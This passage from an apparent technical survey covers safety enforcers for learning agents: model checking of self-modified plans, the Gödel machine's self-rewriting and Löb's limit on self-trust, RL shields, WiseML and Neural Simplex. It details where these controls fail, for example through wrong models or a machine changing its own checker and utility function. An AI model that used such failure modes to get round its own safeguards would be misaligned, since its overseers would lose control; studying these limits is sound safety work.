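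However, an agent that deletes too much may have no sequences left, and an empty plan satisfies every property. Gordon therefore requires the learner to check separately that the plan is not useless, and writes that she is still developing an efficient way to do this.

Adding or widening a transition can break either kind of property, since the new transition might carry a forbidden action. Gordon also considers mutations that take a condition away from one transition and give it to another one leaving the same state. Her results are as follows:

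| Change | Invariants | Response properties | If each agent has its own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or narrow a transition | preserved | preserved | both still preserved |
| Move a condition to an existing transition, or make the agent stay in its current state | preserved | may fail | both may fail |
| Move a condition to a new transition that leads to another state | may fail | may fail | both may fail |
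| Add or widen a transition | may fail | may fail | both may fail |

The changes in the second row preserve invariants because they make no new state or action reachable, so a forbidden action that was unreachable stays unreachable. But they can create new cycles. In Gordon's counterexample, action d must eventually follow action a. Action a originally led from the plan's second state to a third. After the mutation, it leads back to the second state, so the agent can repeat a forever and never take d.

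The last column matters when several agents learn separately, because a change that is provably harmless in one agent's plan can break a property of the group. Suppose L changes its plan so that it stays in its transmitting state where it used to switch to receiving. By itself, L can do nothing it could not do before. Now suppose F delivers, agent I receives and L transmits. Under the original plans, this step moves agent I to its delivering state and L to its receiving state. After the change, agent I still moves to delivering, but L stays in transmitting. At the next step, agent I can only deliver, and L may transmit again, which violates the invariant.

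### Rechecking only what changed

For the remaining mutations, Gordon developed algorithms that repeat only part of the original check. They all assume that the plan satisfied the property before the change.

The first saving comes from rebuilding only part of the joint plan. For three agents with 45 states each and 12 possible joint actions, the table of joint transitions has 45³ × 12 = 1,093,500 entries. A mutation that changes where one agent goes from a given state under one joint action affects only the 45² = 2,025 entries with that agent in that state and that joint action.

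The search can also start later, because a mutation affects only what can happen after the altered transition. The algorithm begins at the joint states that contain that transition, ignores those that the original search never reached, and at first follows only the altered action. For both kinds of property, a plan that passes this shorter check would also pass the full one.

When an agent only widens a transition in a single plan, no new search is needed. For invariants, the algorithm checks whether the original search reached the transition's starting state and, if so, whether the newly allowed action is forbidden. This check is always correct. For response properties, the algorithm rejects any new action that is a trigger. If all the actions already on the transition count as responses, an earlier trigger may depend on them, so the new action must be a response too. The response test never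 approves a harmful change, but it can reject a harmless one because it doesn't look for a response elsewhere in the plan.

Gordon timed the algorithms on random plans for three agents, using five properties of each kind and six runs per property. The average times for agents with 45 states each, including any rebuilding of the joint plan, were:

| Change and property | Full recheck | Fastest incremental recheck |
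|---|---|---|
| General change, invariant | 0.40 s | 0.002 s |
| General change, response property | 0.77 s | 0.09 s |
| Widened transition, invariant | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s |
| Widened transition, response property | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s |

Her claim of a speed-up of up to half a billion times comes from the last row. The figure is correct, but the two programs did different jobs. The full recheck searched for every violation and found an average of 12,553 per run, each of which set off another search. The fast test only returns "succeeds" or "avoid". In the runs with general changes, no mutation caused a violation, and a full recheck of plans of the same size took less than a second. Most of the 48 minutes was therefore spent listing violations, and an agent does not need that list to decide whether to accept a change.

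The plans were also artificial. Gordon removed every transition that carried a trigger so that each plan would satisfy its response property at the start, which meant the property was true only because no trigger ever occurred. On the 45-state plans, half of the fast test's predictions were false alarms. The test produced a warning against the change in about 22 of 30 runs, so roughly two warnings in three were wrong.

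Gordon answers that a test this fast lets the agent try many other mutations in the time one full recheck would take. That works if one acceptable mutation is about as good as another. If the agent needs one particular change, speed doesn't help, and she suggests running a more thorough check after a rejection.

### What the automaton leaves out

The joint plan grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states, and a fourth would raise the number to about 4.1 million. For general changes, the incremental search has the same worst-case complexity as the full one, because a single new transition can make the whole joint plan reachable.

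Gordon leaves plan repair to future work. A failed check can produce a counterexample, but she gives no method for turning it into a better plan, so the agent has to undo the mutation and try another. Her method also excludes plans with probabilities and properties with time limits. It can check that L eventually receives the samples, but not that L receives them within an hour.

The automaton must also describe the real agent. The agents run the same plans that the program checks, which removes one source of error, but the joint plan assumes that they all act in step and always know which relevant actions the others have taken. If agent I misses a signal and wrongly concludes that agent F has not delivered, the agents may enter a combination of states that the search never reached. The plans also leave out quantities like the car's speed or braking rate. To include them, a designer would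 first have to divide them into a finite number of classes. Neural networks have no separate transitions to delete or widen, so they needed other methods of rechecking.

### A program that may rewrite everything

Gordon's agents can change their plans but not the program that checks those plans. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) removed this restriction. He described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that approves rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

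The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software (including the proof searcher), what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function assigns a value to the machine's future, typically the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

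The searcher generates candidate programs together with proofs about them. Its instructions can extend a proof only with an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a recorded observation of the machine's own state, so every step is valid by construction. A candidate takes over when the searcher has proved a theorem of the form

utility of switching at time t > utility of not switching at time t.

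The theorem specifies a time t for the switch because the search takes time, and a switch that was useful a minute ago may no longer be useful. A small routine confirms that t has not passed and then transfers control to the new program, which can overwrite the old software.

Schmidhuber argues that such a rewrite is the best available, not just a local improvement. Not switching means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher would find later. If waiting were worth more, the theorem would be false, and the searcher could not prove it from sound axioms. The left-hand side likewise includes the effects of all the rewrites the new program would later make. He therefore sees no need for a second checker to supervise the first, or a third to supervise the second.

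The theorem is about utility, whereas an invariant has to be true in every state. If the utility is an expected value, a rewrite that slightly raises the risk of an accident can pass when it brings enough reward. Schmidhuber also allows a utility based on the worst case, which is closer to an invariant, and a weaker theorem under which the machine accepts any rewrite that it can prove will leave utility at least as high.

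Unlike the decision program in Simplex, no part of the machine's software is permanently protected. The machine can replace its axioms with theorems derived from them. It can also change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one. This condition is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that the machine might assign itself large rewards. The machine may even delete its proof searcher, for example in an environment where the best policy is to press a lever forever and searching for proofs wastes time. Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) repeats that even rewrites of this kind are optimal with respect to the utility function.

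### How often a proof exists

A machine that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful will miss any improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Rice's theorem adds that no general procedure can decide a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber accepts both results but thinks they restrict the machine less than they appear to. The machine has a finite life and deals with a finite number of events, whereas Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains. Some useful comparisons are also easy to prove. To justify replacing a subroutine with one that runs twice as fast, the machine only has to prove that the new version has higher utility, not calculate the exact utility of either. If the fridge is empty at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30, it can prove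 that it should leave now without first working out the best route.

Finding a proof may still take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short proof-generating programs and divides its time among them according to their prior probability. Up to a constant factor, the search takes as long as the fastest program that would find the proof, but that factor is the inverse of the program's probability. For a program of 20 instructions, each drawn from ten equally likely options, the factor is 10²⁰. Schmidhuber expects the machine to improve its own searcher, but it has to find the proof for the first improvement with the original one.

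He also replies that where no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. This is less convincing, because engineers regularly improve programs by testing them when they cannot prove that the new version is better. Later self-modifying agents replaced the proof with tests for the same reason. Ten years after the first description, Steunebrink called an actual implementation "currently ongoing work" in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California.

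### What the axioms assume

A proof about future reward depends on its axioms about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that an agent can prove theorems of pure mathematics without observing anything, but that agents based on proof must still assume a prior distribution over environments, which gives the probability of each possible environment before any observation.

Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can include ordinary probability theory and a set of possible environments. The machine can then prove statements about expected reward without knowing which environment it is in. This handles uncertainty that the designers have described, but not an environment that they left out. If the axioms give the car's dry-road braking rate as a fixed fact, a valid proof can still lead to a crash in the rain, as with the enforcer that assumed the wrong deceleration. Schmidhuber's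 optimality theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms can still be false.

### Trusting one's own proofs

The most fundamental objection concerns rewrites of the proof searcher. To approve a new searcher, the machine has to show that the rewrites the new searcher will later accept are good. The new searcher will accept them because it has proved them useful, so the machine apparently has to prove that whatever the new searcher proves is true. If the new searcher uses the same axioms as the machine, the machine would be proving that its own reasoning is sound.

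Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in answer to a question from Leon Henkin, rules this out. If □φ stands for "φ is provable", the theorem, as *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) states it, is

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" can also prove φ. A system that could prove its own soundness in general could prove this conditional for every φ, including "0 = 1". It could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system can therefore establish this kind of trust in its own proofs only for statements it can prove anyway.

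*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies the result to machines that modify their source code. A machine can examine a single judgement of its successor before trusting it, but to hand over control it must affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make. It cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the modification.

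Schmidhuber's argument that one proof covers all later rewrites doesn't remove this difficulty, because it explains what a proof would guarantee if the machine found one, whereas Löb's theorem limits which proofs the machine can find. The machine can still act without proving its own soundness, since the routine that hands over control only checks the form of the last theorem. A machine with true axioms would err toward caution, rejecting or never discovering many good changes to its searcher. Some changes may avoid the problem. If a faster searcher leaves more computing time for the program that deals with the outside world, the machine can count that benefit without judging any future proof.

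*Paradoxes of rational agency* describes one solution, which is to restrict which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proposes similar limits. It describes the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate" and argues that guarantees of reliability and progress cannot hold uniformly for unbounded self-improvement, but that designers can recover them by limiting the evaluation and allowing only finitely many proposals. Gordon's agents already worked within limits of this kind. Their plans had finitely many states, each mutation came from a fixed list, and learning never changed the model checker.

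## Reinforcement learning with blocked actions, 2015 to 2020

For the Simplex systems, engineers worked out each safe set separately, from a stopping distance or a Lyapunov function. When a system has finitely many states, a program can compute the safe set. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wrote such a program for hardware designs too complex to verify in full. The program takes a short list of rules and produces a small extra circuit, the shield, which reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) then placed a shield between a learning agent and its environment.

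### Computing a shield

Both papers treat the problem as a game. The system picks actions, and the environment can respond in any way the model permits. The system wins if the game never reaches a forbidden state.

To find the states from which the system can always win, the program starts with all the states that obey the rules. It then removes each state where every available action could lead outside the set. This may leave other states without a safe action, so the program repeats the step until it finds no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie in that region.

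For example, a tank might have levels 0 to 5, where 0 (dry) and 5 (overflowing) are forbidden. In each step, an open valve adds 1 or 2 units and a closed valve removes 0 or 1.

| Level | Result of opening | Result of closing | Allowed by the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | open |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | either |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 | close |
| 4 | 5 or overflow | 3 or 4 | close |

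Every level from 1 to 4 has a safe action, so the program removes nothing. The shield blocks closing at level 1 and opening at levels 3 and 4, and the learner can choose either action at level 2.

Rules about timing make the game harder. Suppose the valve must keep each new setting for at least two steps. A state must then record the level, the valve's setting and whether the valve is free to change. Opening the valve can add 4 units over two steps, which is too much from any permitted level, so the controller can never open it safely. But if the valve stays closed, the tank may run dry. The program therefore removes states in rounds until none are left, which proves that no controller can keep this tank safe.

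If the tank is slightly larger and overflows at 6, a winning region exists, but it leaves the learner little freedom. A closed valve has to stay closed until the level is 1 and then open. The learner has a choice only when the valve is open and free to change and the level is 3. It can then close the valve or fill for one more step.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot water tank whose valve must keep each setting for three seconds. Up to 2 litres can flow in per second while none flows out, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before it can close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The program computed the shield from a game with 602 states in less than a second. The learner had to save energy and discover how the heater's consumption depended on the water level, but the shield needed no information about the heater.

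A winning region is the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the safety rules, given the model. A Simplex safe set can be smaller, because it includes only states that one particular fallback controller is known to handle. But like Gordon's model checker, the program that computes a shield needs a finite model. Alshiekh and colleagues keep their model small by including only what matters to the safety rules.

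### Correcting a circuit without delay

The enforcers described by Schneider and by Ligatti and colleagues could halt a program or hold back an action. A shield for a circuit can do neither, because the circuit has to produce an output at every step. Bloem and colleagues therefore require the shield to correct wrong outputs immediately. They also require minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes the circuit's output only when necessary and as little as possible. The circuit probably has useful behaviour that nobody wrote down as a rule, and needless corrections could destroy it.

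They use traffic lights at the crossing of a highway and a farm road to illustrate the difficulty. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may pass from one road to the other only after both have had red. If the farm road has green and the controller wrongly gives both roads green, the shield can turn both lights red or leave only the farm road green. Both corrections are safe, but they lead to different states, and the shield must choose which state to use when judging the controller's next output. If the controller then gives the highway green, that is legal if both lights were red but a second mistake if the farm road still had green.

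The shield tracks both possibilities and counts a second mistake only when the output fits neither. After a mistake, it may deviate from the controller's output for at most k steps. If another mistake occurs during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to stay close to the controller's output. For the traffic lights, the program found a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second.

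This design assumes that mistakes are rare, which is reasonable for a circuit that engineers already believe is correct. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant without this assumption. A learning agent makes mistakes constantly, especially at the start. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield has no recovery period and checks every action separately.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step, and the agent picks one. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can have more influence over the result by submitting a ranking of actions, from which the shield executes the highest-ranked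 safe one.

When the shield replaces an action, the learner still needs a reward for the action it proposed. Suppose the learner proposes opening the valve at level 3 and the shield closes it instead. If the learner assigns a punishment to opening, it can learn to avoid that action without ever flooding the tank. If it assigns opening the reward that the environment returned for closing, training doesn't discourage the proposal, and the final policy may contain many unsafe choices that the shield has to correct. The shield must stay on after training in either case, because even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

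As in Simplex, the safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent learns, but it does require the model to include everything the environment can do. If the small tank gained 3 units in one step, that would fall outside the model. The construction counts every such case as a win for the system, so the shield would then guarantee nothing. Minimum interference is also relative to the model. The shield blocks an action if the model permits any sequence of environment responses that ends in a violation, however unlikely, so a model that allows for more environment behavior can make the shield block more actions.

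Alshiekh and colleagues also ask whether an algorithm that would normally find the best policy still does so behind a shield. The shield and the environment together form a new environment of the standard kind, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Algorithms that converge in such environments also converge here if the learner observes the shield's state and the way the shield replaces actions doesn't change over time. The learner needs the shield's state because level 3 with a valve that is free to change is a different situation from level 3 with a valve that isn't. Shields that engineers or programs revise during operation, which came later, don't meet the second condition.

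The paper reports four sets of experiments:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls, a moving opponent or, in one grid, staying too long on a bomb. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards, and shielded ones tended to learn faster.
- A simulated car had to drive around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster.
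- In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and not surface needlessly before picking up divers. The shield prevented all violations and made no difference to the score.
- In the hot water tank, shielded and unshielded learners both found the best policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time.

These results show that blocking unsafe actions does not have to slow learning, and can speed it up by removing choices that the agent would otherwise have to rule out by trial and error. However, the results come from small simulated problems, and in the grid worlds the shield had an exact model. Part of the advantage in reward also comes from the scoring, because the unshielded robots received a penalty for each violation.

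A shield that rules out every possible violation may leave no actions available when outcomes are partly random. On slippery ground beside lava, for example, almost any move could end in the lava. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that calculates the risk of each action and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

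### WiseML: rules without a model of the environment

Modeling a complicated environment can be harder than writing a few rules about it. WiseML, which Mallozzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, was meant to predict violations with an abstract model that the system would keep up to date. *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, describes the simpler version they built a year later, in which monitors compare the agent's proposed action with what the agent currently perceives.

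Designers write each rule using one of four patterns:

- absence: a condition is never true
- universality: a condition is always true
- precedence: one condition must have been true before another becomes true
- response: whenever one condition becomes true, another eventually follows

A "meta-monitor" switches each rule on only in the context where it applies. For example, the rule against stepping into water is active only when the agent is near water. In shaping mode, a monitor only adjusts the agent's reward. In enforcing mode, it also blocks the forbidden action and either substitutes one that the designer has specified or has the agent propose another.

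Mallozzi and colleagues tested WiseML in grid worlds with two rooms, a door, a light switch and randomly placed water. The agent sees only the cells around it and cannot see hazards in the next room until it turns on the light. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for stepping into water, which also ends the attempt. It loses 0.005 points for each step, and an agent with WiseML also loses 0.1 for each attempted violation.

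The researchers generated 30 grids in each of five sizes. They trained the agent on each of the 150 grids ten times with WiseML and ten times without it, for a total of 3,000 runs. A run counted as converged if the agent reached the goal reliably and its performance had stabilised within a fixed number of steps.

| Grid | Converged with WiseML | Converged without | Average catastrophes per run without WiseML |
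|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 96% | 78% | 4,484 |
| 9 × 9 | 91% | 48% | 8,302 |
| 11 × 11 | 81% | 33% | 5,970 |
| 13 × 13 | 55% | 9% | 2,664 |
| 15 × 15 | 66% | 2% | 3,053 |

Agents with WiseML had no catastrophes. In the runs that converged, they also needed 39 to 55 per cent fewer steps, by the paper's measure of speed. The 55 per cent figure is for the largest grids and rests on very little data, since 2 per cent of 300 runs is six.

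Blocking dangerous actions explains only part of the large difference in convergence. Two of the five rules require the agent to turn on a light that is off and to open a closed door, and WiseML carries out these actions itself. Mallozzi and colleagues describe the rules as unrelated to the agent's task but also call turning on the light an implicit sub-goal. An agent with WiseML therefore gets part of the solution from the designer. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of this help, the blocking and the reward penalties.

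The safety result is also limited because it assumes perfect perception. A monitor that failed to recognise water would let the agent step into it. Checking one action ahead was enough because an agent facing water can always turn or wait. A moving car cannot always stop or turn in time, so its monitor needs a safe set, which contains only states from which the car can remain safe.

Response rules are liveness properties, so WiseML requires the response at the next step instead of "eventually". In these grids the required action was always possible immediately, but in other environments this stricter requirement could forbid harmless delays or require an impossible action. Mallozzi and colleagues intend the monitors to remain active after training but tested them only during learning.

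### Neural Simplex: retraining after an intervention

In the original Simplex architecture, a controller that had triggered the fallback stayed disabled until someone turned it back on. This makes sense for a fixed program, which would probably make the same mistake again, but a neural network can learn from the mistake. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a module that retrains the network while the fallback has control, and a rule for returning control to the network.

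The switching rule is the usual one, and Phan and colleagues call an action that fails it "unrecoverable". After a switch, the fallback controls the plant while the network keeps proposing actions, which the system doesn't execute. At each step, the retraining module simulates the proposed action and stores the result with a large negative reward if the action was unrecoverable, or an ordinary performance reward otherwise. It never trains the network on the fallback's actions, because the network might learn to imitate a controller designed only for safety.

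The network regains control when a short simulation shows that it would not soon trigger the fallback again, or when the plant is far enough from the edge of the safe set. This rule affects performance but not safety, because every later proposal must still pass the action check.

Phan and colleagues' first main test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. Its fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a random safe heading and drives on. The safe set uses the same stopping formula as the car. With a maximum deceleration of 1.6 m/s², a required clearance of 0.2 m and 0.01 m for gaps between the sensors' lines of sight, the nearest obstacle must be at least

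0.21 + v²/3.2

metres away. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, that is 0.41 m. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which prevents rapid switching between the controllers.

The researchers ran the system from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 runs, for a total of 70,974 steps, each of which produced one retraining update. That is about 156 steps per affected run, roughly as long as an ordinary trip to the target, so these interventions were expensive. To find out what the network had learned, they then tested it without the fallback from 1,000 starting points:

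| Retraining updates | Proposed an unrecoverable action | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| about 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Another 3 million updates of ordinary training helped much less, leaving 78 unrecoverable runs and 879 successes. Phan and colleagues explain that retraining concentrates on situations where the network makes mistakes, whereas ordinary training starts from random positions. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the table shows only how well the network learned this one course. Even after retraining, the rover would have needed its fallback in 8 of 1,000 runs.

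The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose dangerously, and the device cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. The fallback can only turn off the pump, so a state is safe if glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off from then on.

Phan and colleagues deliberately trained the network too little, to represent cases such as a controller trained for a patient with different physiology. It triggered the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the fallback, the original network proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained network in none. Its average return also rose from 824 to 2,402. The improvement is striking, but the starting point was intentionally bad. (The paper also gives the number of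 retraining updates as 61, which is hard to reconcile with 250 interventions.)

As in Black-Box Simplex, the check needs an accurate model of the plant, which for the artificial pancreas is the individual patient. Retraining the network can't correct errors in that model, and Phan and colleagues leave handling them to future work.

### Whether the learner comes to depend on the enforcer

Phan and colleagues also compared two ways of learning from a blocked action. In the first, the enforcer replaced the action with the fallback's, and the learner trained on the replacement as if it were the learner's own choice. In the second, the learner trained on its own action with a penalty, and the fallback then ended the run safely. They used each method with two standard learning algorithms to train inverted-pendulum controllers for a million steps, then tested the controllers without the enforcer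 from 1,000 starting states.

The controllers trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps, while those trained with penalties never proposed one. Replacing blocked actions with random safe actions instead of the fallback's actions did not change this result.

A likely explanation is that a learner trained only on safe actions has no data about unsafe ones. It estimates their value from similar actions that went well, and has no data to correct those estimates. While the enforcer is on, a wrong estimate does little harm because the enforcer replaces the unsafe action.

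This result seems to conflict with an experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues. In their larger grid world, the only robot to find the best path submitted rankings of three actions and was not penalized for corrected ones. Robots that were penalized settled on worse paths. But Alshiekh and colleagues left the shield on during testing, whereas Phan and colleagues removed it, and an agent can perform very well with a shield and still propose actions that would be disastrous without one.

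Even when the enforcer is permanent, there are reasons to prefer an agent that rarely needs correction. The fallback usually performs worse than the learner, as the rover's long interventions show. If the enforcer's model is wrong, a learner that has never learned to avoid danger provides no backup.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a shield that intervenes only when the agent is about to do something unsafe may have to force a safe but poor course of action. An agent that had learned where the shield would intervene could have chosen a better route earlier.

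Designers may also want to remove a shield that is more conservative than necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that agents had relied too heavily on a shield when it was suddenly switched off, and proposes fading it out instead. The shield is active at each step with a probability that decreases over time, so the agent begins to experience the consequences of actions the shield used to block. This gives up the guarantee during the transition, and the paper recommends it for cases where entering a forbidden state is "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

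The fallback's actions can still be useful training data if the learner has other data as well. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), a successor to Neural Simplex, favors retraining on them because this avoids the overhead of simulation. Its network has already completed initial training, and the system keeps the samples from it. By contrast, the pendulum controllers that failed had learned from replaced actions from the beginning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly advises that in shielded training the critic, which estimates how good actions are, should learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe one the agent proposed.

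Recent evidence suggests that combining a shield with a penalty can improve performance as well as safety. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents had to control a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadrotor while sending commands as rarely as possible. Removing both the shield and its penalty shortened the average interval between commands by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. Because the researchers removed the two together, the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

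### Correcting the environment or the policy

When actions are numbers, such as an acceleration or a voltage, an enforcer can replace an unsafe action u with the nearest safe one, the u′ that minimises (u′ − u)². *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) carefully compares two ways to learn with this kind of correction.

One way to train a learner whose actions an enforcer corrects is to treat the correction as part of the environment. The learner proposes any action and observes what happens, without being told that the enforcer changed the action. The learning algorithm doesn't have to change. The other way is to make the correction the last stage of the policy. The learner can then calculate how a small change in its proposal would change the corrected action and use this to update itself, but this takes more computation.

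Both methods suffer from what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, in which the enforcer replaces many unsafe actions with the same safe one. When the car is at 20 m/s with 50 m to go, holding its speed is barely safe, so the enforcer replaces any positive acceleration with zero. Proposals of 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s² all have the same effect and earn the same reward, so the learner gets no signal that 0.5 was closer to being acceptable than 2.

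If the correction is part of the policy, the gradient calculation includes the corrected acceleration, min(u, 0), whose slope is 1 for negative u and 0 for positive u. A gradient-based learner therefore gets no signal from any positive proposal. With several action variables, it loses only the part of the signal perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set, and can still learn to move along the boundary. If the correction is part of the environment, the critic has to estimate its effect from experience. The estimate is approximate, which helps here because the learner may still get some signal where the exact slope is zero.

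A penalty proportional to the size of the correction restores the missing information. If the penalty is w points per m/s² of correction, the three proposals lose 0.5w, w and 2w points, so the learner always gains by moving its proposals towards the safe set. The best safe policy incurs no penalty because its actions never need correcting. A fixed penalty is the same for every correction, so it doesn't reward the learner for getting closer to the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with proportional penalties often did better than those with fixed penalties or none, and a 2025 experiment that confirmed the finding on real quadrotors.

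Correcting actions in the environment and correcting them in the policy provably have the same best achievable performance under mild assumptions, so the differences come from how easily each method learns. In experiments, aliasing did more harm when the correction was part of the policy. With a comparable penalty added, the policy version matched or outperformed the penalised environment version on a range of tasks. Designers who want to keep an existing algorithm can put the correction in the environment and add a proportional penalty, but the policy version's extra computation may be worthwhile on some tasks.

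The comparison covers only correction to the nearest safe action. It assumes that the safe actions in each state form a convex set (one with no holes or indentations) and that the enforcer already has the correct safe set. Its results therefore concern how well an agent learns when the enforcer's model is correct.

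## Enforcers that learn their model of the world, 2012 to 2025

The Simplex systems and shields described so far depend on a model that engineers write before release. If the model is wrong, the enforcer can admit a command that it should reject. For example, on a wet road the car's enforcer may use b = 5 m/s² when the brakes can provide only 4 m/s². It lets the car continue at 20 m/s until it is 40 m from the obstacle, and the car hits the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s (the square root of 400 − 2 × 4 × 40) despite braking fully from that point.

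A safer rule is to assume the lowest braking rate that the data allow. If the brakes really manage 4 m/s², different assumptions lead to these results at 20 m/s:

| Assumed braking rate | Gap at which the car must brake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | stops 16.7 m before the obstacle |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | stops just at the obstacle |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s |

When measurements raise the bound from 3 to 4, the car can keep its speed for another 16.7 m. Raising the bound to 5 would add 10 m more but lose the guarantee. An estimate that is too high does much more harm than one that is too low, so an enforcer should learn a cautious bound on the braking rate, not just a best guess.

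### Learning how large a disturbance can be

Gillula and Tomlin began developing enforcers of this kind for quadrotors (four-rotor drones) in 2012. In 2014, Akametalu and colleagues added a statistical estimate of the part of the drone's motion that its model does not explain. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) combined and extended this work.

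They describe the drone's motion with a known model plus a disturbance, which stands for all the forces that the model leaves out and may differ from state to state. The enforcer learns the disturbance in a loop:

1. It starts with a wide range for the disturbance, such as ±1.5 m/s² everywhere, and a safe set computed from that range.
2. As the drone flies, the enforcer subtracts the acceleration that the model predicts from the acceleration it measures. The difference is a noisy measurement of the disturbance at that height and speed.
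3. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from scattered measurements, gives a mean and a standard deviation for the disturbance at every state. The standard deviation is small near earlier measurements and larger elsewhere.
4. The enforcer takes the range that should contain the disturbance with 95 per cent probability, computes a new safe set from it, and returns to the second step.

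The enforcer computes the safe set by solving a game, as for a shield, but with continuous states. The controller tries to keep the drone between floor and ceiling against a disturbance that can take any value in its range. The enforcer solves a differential equation on a grid of states to give each state a value V, the smallest margin the drone will ever have if the controller makes the best possible choices and the disturbance is the worst possible. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. For the car, V is the gap that would remain after full braking at the lowest rate considered possible. With 60 m to go at 20 m/s and a lowest rate of 4 m/s², V is 10 m.

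The learner may take any action while V is positive. When V reaches zero, the enforcer applies the action that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance.

Computing a new safe set takes seconds or minutes, and measurements made in the meantime may show that the current one is wrong, so Fisac and colleagues added a confidence check. In an invented example, the enforcer estimates the disturbance at some height as −0.4 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2, and uses a range of about −0.8 to 0. If new measurements move the mean to 0 and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability that the range contains the true value falls from 95 to about 50 per cent. Once this probability drops below a chosen threshold, the enforcer takes control, even if V is still well above zero, and moves the drone towards states with a higher V. The learner gets control back when confidence recovers.

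Intervening early leaves more room for errors in the model. To leave the safe set, the drone has to pass through every value of V between its current one and zero. If the disturbance range is correct at all the states that share just one of these values, the safe action can stop the drone there, even if the model is wrong elsewhere. A drone that retreats while V is high has more values left at which it could be stopped before it reaches the floor.

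Ideally, the enforcer would calculate the probability that at least one of these barriers holds. That requires the range to be correct at many states at once, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at a time. In their experiments, Fisac and colleagues therefore used a check that needs less computation and considers only the drone's current state. It gives a probability that V will not fall at that moment, but no probability that the drone will stay safe for the whole flight.

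### Three flights

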